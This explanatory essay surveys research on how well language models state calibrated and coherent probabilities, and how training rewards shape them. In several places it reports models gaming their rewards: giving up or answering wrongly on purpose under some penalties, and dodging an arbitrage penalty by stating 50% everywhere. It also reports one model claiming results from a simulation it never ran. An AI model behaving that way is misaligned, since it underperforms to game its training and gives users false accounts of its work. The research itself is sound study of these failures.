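Deception is harder to detect. Smolin and Wilder point out that accusing a model of deception presupposes that it has a belief its statements contradict. Suppose a model is accused of telling customers that a product is safe while believing it is unsafe. An investigator could look for that belief in choices the model makes for other purposes, such as whether it recommends an inspection or buys insurance on the company's behalf. If those choices fit a 60% risk while the model tells customers 5%, the investigator has found a discrepancy. But if the model always chose as though the risk were 5%, comparing its words with its choices would not reveal the lie.

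A mentalist wants to know whether an internal state causes both the stated probability and the choice. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity and see how its output changes, which Herrmann and Levinstein list among the advantages of studying models rather than people. Suppose a researcher found a state that encoded the probability of illness, and raising that probability made the model state a higher one and order more tests. That would be good evidence that the model uses the state in the way people are supposed to use credences. The experiment would settle a bet on whether the state has these effects, but a bet on whether it is a credence would still depend on the definition of credence, and Keeling and Street, Herrmann and Levinstein, and the interpretationists don't all use the same one.

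## Does training on a scoring rule make a model calibrated?

A researcher can tell a language model in a prompt that its probabilities will be scored, but the score doesn't change the model. In training, a developer scores many thousands of the model's replies and uses the scores to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its token probabilities, so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This doesn't depend on the model having desires, so it avoids the problem that a model owns nothing and can't spend a prize.

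Instructions in a prompt seem to do very little for calibration. Yamin and colleagues mentioned a squared-error score in the prompt, but it made no clear difference to GPT-5 or DeepSeek. In the prompt for the Kalshi questions, Nel told all five models to "be calibrated" and explained what that meant, but they were still overconfident.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Developers publish little about their models' calibration. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included calibration curves, but a survey in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), which covers the reports on more than 20 later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, lists none that gives calibration figures. The evidence therefore comes from outside tests.

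For five models of late 2025, Nel reports calibration errors between 0.120 and 0.395. The misunderstanding described earlier, about which event the number referred to, inflates the higher figures. It is safer to compare each model's average confidence in the side it favoured with the share of its answers that were right:

| Model | Reported calibration error | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap in points |
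|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

Several of the 15 commercial models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested in 2026 did much better on multiple-choice questions. GPT-5 had a calibration error of 0.067, Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.069 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 0.086, not far from the human volunteer's 0.053. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident on all four kinds of question in the test.

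Two of these models appear badly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Scale AI runs the exam's leaderboard and calculates a calibration error from the confidence each model states. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that, as of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 46% and answered 34% of the questions correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an error of 50% and answered 46% correctly. This version of the error gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The answer key also has mistakes, and one investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. But these problems probably don't explain most of the error. The models' confidence apparently doesn't fall nearly enough when the questions get harder.

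Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models whether portraits were photographs or AI images. Most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. Among those tested in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below its accuracy. But across the 19 models, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

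GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did far worse at predicting its own success in mathematical research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Removing unsuitable problems left 87. The model spent about three weeks on these and solved nine, with proofs in Lean.

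| Stated probability of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model's average stated probability of solving a problem was 62%, but it solved only 10% of them. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093. The request caused some of this overconfidence because it required 100 problems with stated probabilities of at least 50%, even if the model could find only 30 that it had a real 50% chance of solving. But that requirement doesn't explain why the model gave probabilities of 70% or more to 26 problems, of which it solved six.

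Its stated probabilities were still useful for choosing which problems to work on. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for uninformative forecasts and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on how the forecasts are ranked, which calibration error doesn't measure, so subtracting 40 points from every forecast would leave it unchanged.

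### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

In the usual kind of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts each question several times, and a program compares the answers with a key. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the model scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess stated with 100% confidence gets as much reinforcement as a well-founded right answer.

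Tan and colleagues describe a remedy from Kalai and colleagues, whose analysis of guessing appeared in *Nature* in 2026. The grader announces a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining still earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. Models mostly ignored such penalties when Wang, Zhou and colleagues described them in a prompt, but penalties applied during training would change the model's weights.

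### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q along with each answer. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Suppose the model attempts one question four times.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, 90% sure | 0.99 |
| Right, 60% sure | 0.84 |
| Wrong, 60% sure | −0.36 |
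| Wrong, 90% sure | −0.81 |

The average is 0.165. The training program makes replies above the average more likely and replies below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from it, so it penalizes the confident mistake most.

As explained under scoring rules, this reward is highest on average when the model reports its honest confidence in the answer it gives. An answer with a chance p of being right then earns p² on average, so the model also does best to give its most likely answer. For example, if one candidate answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, they earn 0.36 and 0.09 on average when reported with honest confidence. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0.

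The same reward also comes out of Kalai and colleagues' quizzes. Imagine one quiz for every threshold t between 0 and 1, give each the weight 2(1 − t), and let the model count as answering in every quiz whose threshold is below its stated confidence q. Then its total is

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \quad\text{if right,}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

which is Damani and colleagues' reward. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant bonus, every reward of this general type that favours both honesty and effort is a weighted collection of such quizzes. Rewarding only correctness amounts to putting all the weight on the quiz with a threshold of zero, where guessing is free.

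The logarithmic score is also proper, but it can't simply replace the Brier score here. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, an honest report has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.67. Adding 1 point for correctness brings the expected total to 0.40 − 0.67, or −0.27, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose with a confidence near 0%, which scores about 0. The same is true whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger bonus lowers that limit but never removes it, because as the chance rises from zero, the expected loss at first grows faster than the expected bonus. Damani and colleagues show that any proper rule with a bounded penalty works if the bonus for correctness is big enough.

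Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

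| Test and training | Share correct | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Other sets, before training | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Other sets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
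| Other sets, with Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model's figures are what it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. With 37% of its HotpotQA answers wrong, its calibration error and Brier score would both be 0.37, and its AUROC would be 0.50. The Brier penalty removed this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

Training with the Brier penalty reduced calibration error more than prompting did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Outside HotpotQA, the prompt lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.39, while the Brier-trained model had an error of 0.26 without the analysis. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this training method by also using the confidence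 a model states about its reasoning.

### Scoring every number at once

ConfTuner uses the Brier score without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let a model answer a question and stop at the point where it is about to write its confidence. They read off the probability w of each whole number i from 0 to 100 and calculate

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

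Suppose the model would write 90 as its confidence with a probability of 0.8 and 40 with a probability of 0.2, and the answer is wrong. The loss is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.4², or 0.68. Training lowers the probability of 90 and raises that of smaller numbers, including numbers the model would almost never write, whereas Damani and colleagues' method learns only from the one number the model wrote in each reply. If an answer has a 66.7% chance of being right, the loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on 67.

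ConfTuner leaves the choice of answer out of the loss, so the model can't reduce its loss by answering wrongly on purpose, but it also doesn't learn to answer better. With only 2,000 questions and four minutes of training, Li and colleagues lowered the calibration error of Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA from 0.48 to 0.04. With a similar Qwen model, the error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

A Llama model trained to rate GPT-4o's answers had a calibration error of 0.11 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.26 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. So one model can be good at forecasting whether another model is right. This makes good calibration after training weaker evidence that a model has learned to report its own credence, since it could instead have learned which kinds of questions tend to be answered incorrectly.

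### Rewards that teach a model to fail

The danger of deliberate mistakes is real. Tan and colleagues trained three small open models with various rewards. When they rewarded Qwen 2.5 3B by the Brier score alone, or by the logarithmic score alone, its share of right answers fell to nearly zero on all four sets of questions. Adding a point for correctness helped only if the penalty was small enough. These are the shares of right answers on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs:

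| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With a doubled Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model would therefore be expected to give up on questions it will probably get wrong, and the losses were proportionally worst on the hard ones. Some of its replies were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

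The theory predicts the direction of the damage much better than its size. On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty made the model fail every problem, including those it could otherwise solve more than half the time. On another set, the penalty did almost no harm, although the model solved only a third of the hard problems and, according to the theory, should have abandoned many of them. A reward that is completely safe according to the theory, with an unlimited penalty for mistakes made with certainty, still lowered the share of right answers on the easier problems in the first set from 53% to 33%.

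Tan and colleagues also made the logarithmic score usable. If its weight is 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, an honest attempt is worth making whenever its chance of success is above 1 in 203, and a developer can forbid confidences more extreme than that. Accuracy was then about the same as when training rewarded correctness alone.

Some strictly proper rewards penalize overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others do the opposite. The Brier penalty treats the two equally. An ideally trained model would report p under any strictly proper reward, but real training is imperfect, and the models mostly erred in the direction their reward penalized less. A developer who worries more about overconfident answers therefore has a reason to choose a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

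### The habit of writing high numbers

A model can learn from a score only if it sometimes states a confidence that would score well. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before training on a scoring rule, three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of the answers were wrong.

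They prove that the push towards a number is proportional to how often the model already writes it. If the model writes number c with probability π, its expected score is u, and the average expected score is ū, the push is

$$\pi_c\,(u_c - \bar{u})$$

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right, but states 95% confidence in 99 replies out of 100 and 40% in the other. The expected scores are −0.54 for stating 95% and −0.24 for stating 40%, so training pushes the model towards 40% with a strength of about 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. If the model stated each number half the time, the push would be about 0.076, roughly 25 times stronger.

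Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward and found that its confidence still fell too little on harder problems. Its share of right answers was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The leading models show the same failing on Humanity's Last Exam.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, comes before the reinforcement learning. They have the model answer each training question 50 times and set a target confidence for each reply, halfway between the success rate on that question and the reply's score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, for an average of 60%. They then choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often, and train the model to state those targets. The model learns confidence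 from all the replies but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn faulty reasoning.

After CalibSFT, training with the same reward led to a calibration error of 0.086 instead of 0.145 on mathematics, and 0.182 instead of 0.312 on other subjects. The share of right answers rose slightly. CalibSFT also lowered the calibration error with four other training methods.

### Better informed, or only less confident?

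A model that always writes 100% can improve its Brier score a great deal by learning to write 60% every time, which improves calibration but not resolution. Much of the improvement in these experiments could come from this kind of change. In Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA results, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. Replacing every 100% with 63%, the model's overall success rate, would have lowered it to 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.23, without any new information about individual answers.

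A model's calibration error can fall without any improvement in how well its probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. After CalibSFT without reinforcement learning, calibration error on subjects other than mathematics fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61. Li and colleagues report a similar case for Ministral, another small model. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning, its calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.18 while its AUROC stayed at 0.51, barely better than chance.

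Elsewhere the numbers did become more informative. Damani and colleagues' reward produced an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other sets, compared with 0.50 on both after training on correctness alone. Lowering confidence uniformly couldn't have caused that increase. Li and colleagues also asked their trained models for "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage. With these words, Llama's AUROC averaged 0.63 over the four sets it hadn't trained on, up from 0.57 before training. A habit of writing smaller numbers wouldn't help the model choose between words, so this is fairly good evidence that it had learned something about its answers, although 0.63 is still a weak signal.

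### Does calibration carry over to other questions?

The table gives calibration errors before any of this training and after it, both for new questions of the kind used in training and for questions of other kinds. For Li and colleagues, the figures for other kinds are averages over four question sets, which do not include HotpotQA.

| Training | Same kind, before | Same kind, after | Other kinds, before | Other kinds, after |
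|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues, Llama | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Li and colleagues, Ministral | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, with CalibSFT | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

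Training reduced the error in every case, but in every row except one the remaining error was at least twice as large on kinds of question the model was not trained on. An error of 0.2 is serious because a model that writes 90% might be right 70% of the time. The models are all small, with at most about 8 billion weights, and a larger one might generalise better.

All of these tests have answer keys, and none concerns future events. In principle, a developer can also train a model on forecasts, using questions whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ends. The Brier score alone is then a safe reward, since a model that gives a probability of rain can't choose whether it rains. Tan and colleagues mention forecasting as a use for stated confidence, citing 2025 work by Turtel and colleagues. But good calibration on trivia is weak evidence of good calibration on forecasts.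 A model can learn that it tends to be wrong about obscure films without learning how often governments miss deadlines. Claude Opus 4.5's small gap on the Kalshi questions shows that a general-purpose model can come fairly close to good calibration on forecasts, although outsiders can't tell whether training on scores contributed.

The nearest evidence on claims that a model can't check comes from questions ffrench-Constant and colleagues call "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models mostly gave their answers a probability of 25%, and the best ones were slightly underconfident, because they guessed right more than a quarter of the time. So the models can recognise questions they have no means of answering. But the prompt told them that 25 means a random guess among four options, and the person who wrote the question knew the kiosk's colour.

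When nobody knows the answer to a question, a scoring rule can't be used to train or test a model's probability for it. It is also unclear what a model trained on other questions would be predicting. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers as right only if they matched the answer key exactly, so the reward trained the model to predict a match with the key. On most questions, that is close to predicting the truth. But suppose someone asks the same model whether fire damaged a certain church in 1420, and no record survives. If the model answers 30%, there is no key to match, and its training gives only indirect support for treating that number as the probability of a fire.

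## What can coherence tests show when no outcome is known?

If no record survives, nobody can score a model's 30% probability that a church burned in 1420. But a researcher can ask, in a new conversation, how likely it is that the church didn't burn. Suppose the model answers 85%. An opponent could sell it a ticket on each claim, for 30p and 85p, that pays £1 if the claim is true. The opponent would collect £1.15 and pay out £1 either way, because exactly one claim is true. People can therefore settle the pair without knowing whether the church burned, although neither bet meets Pitowsky's requirement on its own.

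This assumes that the tickets pay out according to what is true. If the model's answers were about documented fires instead, the 27% and 14% in the earlier example could be coherent.

### The largest guaranteed profit

With many questions, a Dutch book can be hard to spot. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the most profitable one by computer. They list the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish, and set M_ij to 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and to 0 if it doesn't. The model's stated probability p_i is the price of a £1 ticket on event i. An opponent buys b_i tickets, or sells them if b_i is negative, and gains b_i(M_ij − p_i) in outcome j. The arbitrage profit is the most that the opponent can guarantee with tickets whose face values add up to £1:

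$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. For the church, the opponent sells half a ticket on each claim and makes 7.5p.

The profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance means the largest change to any one number. The nearest coherent answers for the church are 22.5% and 77.5%, each 7.5 points away. The profit can't exceed this distance. Under the coherent probabilities, each £1 ticket is mispriced by at most 7.5p, so the expected gain on £1 worth of tickets is at most 7.5p, and a guaranteed gain can't be larger than the expected gain. The minimax theorem, a standard result about games, shows that the opponent can always reach this limit.

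In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model estimated how far a share price would move the next day, in units of its recent standard deviation.

| Next day's return | Stated probability | Nearest coherent probability | Opponent's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | Buys a third of a ticket |
| From −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | Sells a third of a ticket |

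The two parts add up to 0.7833, but the model assigned 0.8167 to the whole. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the opponent keeps a third of the difference, about 0.011.

### A hundredfold spread

Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date from late 2025. For each one, they showed 15 models the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without its name, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked each question in a separate session. With the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

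The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.0021, or about a fifth of a penny per £1. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.199, roughly a hundred times as much. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, probably because nobody can predict daily returns well. Even so, the more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

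Part of this connection is mathematical. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a 2009 theorem by Predd and colleagues, which shows that replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, measured by squared distance, improves the total Brier score whatever the facts are. For example, 30% for a fire at the church and 85% for no fire become 22.5% and 77.5%. This lowers the total from 1.2125 to 1.20125 if the church burned, and from 0.1125 to 0.10125 if it didn't. A researcher can therefore know that the repaired pair has a better total score without knowing whether the church burned. But an individual forecast can get worse, since 22.5% is a worse forecast of a fire than 30% if there was one.

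The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Questions about two stocks or several days produced more incoherence. Adding questions can never lower the arbitrage profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. The sets with tighter logical links still had higher profits. Naming the company raised the profit a little, and adding a news headline raised it a lot.

Irrelevant remarks also mattered, in some cases increasing the profit about tenfold. Two of the most damaging were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a note that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. The second is a slightly unfair test, because the user gives 70% to whatever event the question is about. Suppose a model would otherwise give an event 20% and its complement 80%, but treats the user's feeling as weak evidence and moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 70%. Its answers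 are then 25% and 79%, which add up to 104%, though each may be reasonable given the information in its own session. The remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" also raised the profit, which is much harder to excuse.

### Ten checks for forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested ten rules separately. One is that the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, must equal the probability of both. This paper also measured violations by an opponent's profit, but the opponent trades at prices based on the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. For example, answers of 50% and 60% for a claim and its negation add up to 110%, and answers of 89% and 1% add up to 90%, so both pairs are off by ten points. The linear program gives both pairs 0.05, but the logarithmic profit is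 0.010 for the first and 0.057 for the second.

In more than half of the tests, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule at least as badly as a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. Paleka and colleagues then used questions that had since been settled to test whether a forecaster's violations predict its Brier score. This table gives the correlations for three of the rules.

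| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(P) × P(Q given P) = P(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Following the conditional rule was a good guide to a forecaster's accuracy, but following the negation rule was an unreliable one. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the first two checks but fails the third, the conditional rule, which requires the probability of both events happening to be half of 50%, or 25%. There were few forecasters, and better models may simply be better at both forecasting accurately and staying coherent.

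Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The resulting forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules, and they weren't reliably more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem about repairs, which guarantees a better total score over all the related questions. The program returned only the answer to the original question, which a repair can make worse.

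### Which laws of probability do models break?

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models for probabilities involving pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The models' errors resembled people's, and Zhu and Griffiths explain them by a pull towards 50%, as if each answer combined some evidence with a prior centred there. Suppose every answer moves a fifth of the way from a coherent probability to 50%. The answers for a claim and its negation still add up to 100%, so a negation test detects no error. But "rain" plus "cold without rain" now exceeds "rain or cold" by 10 points, because each answer is four-fifths of the coherent probability plus 10 points, and the sum includes those 10 points twice.

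Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, collected 517 claims whose truth is uncertain. They compare such claims to what archaeologists infer about the diets of the first Americans from carbon isotopes in bones. They wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim, then used 117 claims to choose a prompt and the other 400 to test models. They tested GPT-4o on only 100 claims. In 59% of cases, the probabilities it gave a claim and its negation added up to less than 90% or more than 110%. It gave the more specific version a lower probability only 66% of the time, but this understates its coherence because Freedman and Toni counted equal probabilities as failures. The laws of probability allow two similar claims to be equally likely, and a model that rounds to the nearest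 5% will often give them the same number. Asking the models to think step by step made little difference.

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, September 2026) compared token probabilities with stated ones. The test used texts to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't. Under the negation rule, the probabilities of "yes" to these two questions should add up to 1. For Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by an average of 0.293 when the probabilities were read from the tokens and 0.122 when the model stated them. In 196 of 480 cases, the token probabilities favoured "no" both to "the label is X" and to "the label is not X". Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, did better, with an average error of 0.064, but this was still about five times what random variation between repeated answers would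 produce. The paper also cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 obeyed the negation rule almost perfectly.

Calibration training doesn't necessarily fix these errors. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports that common ways of lowering calibration error left violations of the laws unchanged. Models were less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time.

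### Updating on evidence

Coherence also governs how probabilities should change with new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of a claim are multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the odds of a fire are 3 to 7, and a charred beam is four times as likely to be found if there was a fire, then finding one raises the odds to 12 to 7, a probability of about 63%.

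Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with a game of 20 questions about animals. They calculated what a model's probabilities should have been after each answer from the model's own estimates of how likely that answer was for each animal. The models soon drifted far from the correct updates without reasoning, but Google's Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions with it. A researcher could use the same method for the church, since it checks only whether the model's numbers are consistent with each other.

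They also invented worlds of fictional proteins in which every probability was known. When a formula existed, reasoning models calculated almost exactly the right answers. When the problem required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but sometimes reported results from a simulation it hadn't run. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

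### Must a next-word predictor be incoherent?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that incoherence is built into language models. When asked how likely an event is, a model predicts which statement about probability will come next, and Goldstein holds that this differs from judging the event's likelihood.

In his example, A and B can't both happen, and the model divides its token probability among the answers implied by three hypotheses:

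| Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Every row is coherent, but the model's answers may not be if the software always picks the most likely one. For A, that is "30%", which has a probability of 0.4, more than either of the other two answers. For B, it is "40%", for the same reason. For "A or B", it is "30%", with a probability of 0.6, because the last two rows agree. The model will then pay $30 and $40 for tickets that pay $100 on A and B, and sell a similar ticket on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would average the rows, weighted by their probabilities, and answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent. Drawing answers at random doesn't solve the problem, since the model may then give different answers even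 to the same question.

The argument depends on the model spreading its probability over several numbers, with less than half on any one hypothesis. Goldstein expects this because human writing about likelihoods varies and training discourages extreme predictions. But in the stock experiment, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts for 95% of the questions, even though the software drew tokens at random. A model that was nearly certain to write "21%", "25%" and "46%" would be coherent, and nothing in its architecture prevents this.

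The same result suggests that GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence has a different cause. Goldstein assumes that token probabilities respect the meanings of questions, so that the answers about A, B and "A or B" all derive from the same hypotheses. If GPT-OSS-120B had met that condition, its nearly fixed answers would have been coherent. They weren't, so it must have treated logically related questions differently. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* proves that a probability distribution over strings of text can't obey the laws of logic. That doesn't rule out coherent stated probabilities either, because the numbers a model writes don't have to equal the probabilities of the strings it writes them about.

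Goldstein also sets aside the training that follows pretraining, which can matter a great deal. Training with a Brier reward favours the probability that best matches the outcomes, even if people rarely write that number. So the "never" in his title is too strong, although he is right that training a model to predict text does not particularly push it towards coherent probabilities.

Dragonevskiy proves a narrower version of this last point. If a body of text has two authors with recognisable styles, and one asserts a claim that the other denies, a perfect predictor might give the claim 70% after a question in the first author's style and 30% after one in the second's. An opponent can buy a ticket at 30p, sell one at 70p and keep 40p. More data won't remove the gap, because the style is evidence of who is writing. But when a user just happens to phrase a question in one of those styles, the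 style isn't evidence about the claim. Dragonevskiy concludes that developers have to add a training penalty that compares answers to the same claim across wordings.

### Do separate sessions make one bettor?

Goldstein accepts that his argument may not apply within a single conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. The evidence supports this. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit fell almost to zero. Across separate chats, Filbry and colleagues found that Dutch books were possible in more than half of their tests for nearly every model and rule. Within one chat, the rate was 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one test in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

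Reasoning before answering can also help across separate sessions. A model asked only about "A or B" can estimate A and B as it reasons and add them up. But its answers will agree across sessions only if it reaches the same estimates each time. Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems doing scientific research should keep an explicit record of their probabilities and carry it from one conversation to the next.

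Whether incoherence across sessions is a fault depends on how people use the answers. If one person puts the probability of a fire at 30% and another puts the probability of no fire at 85%, an opponent can profit by betting against both, though neither person has been irrational. Two sessions with different prompts are in some ways like two people. But an insurer that sets thousands of prices by asking a model in separate sessions could lose money to a customer who exploits inconsistent prices, so for the insurer the sessions together count as one bettor.

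### Training against an opponent

Since the linear program needs no outcomes, developers could use arbitrage profit as a penalty in training. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes this, and Andrews and Sarkar add that the program provides an exact reward for a whole set of answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid such a penalty without forecasting any better.

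Dragonevskiy's experiments show that this risk is real. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, to answer factual questions, and penalized it by the profit an opponent made betting against its answers. The opponent looked for cases where the probabilities of a claim and its negation didn't add up to 1, or where a claim got different probabilities in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false one. Two of the four runs went wrong. In some cases the model gave everything 50%, and in others it gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

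Adding a Brier penalty on claims with known answers mostly solved the problem. These are averages over ten runs:

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | With Brier and profit penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from the two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| New factual questions answered correctly | 55% | 83% | 85% |

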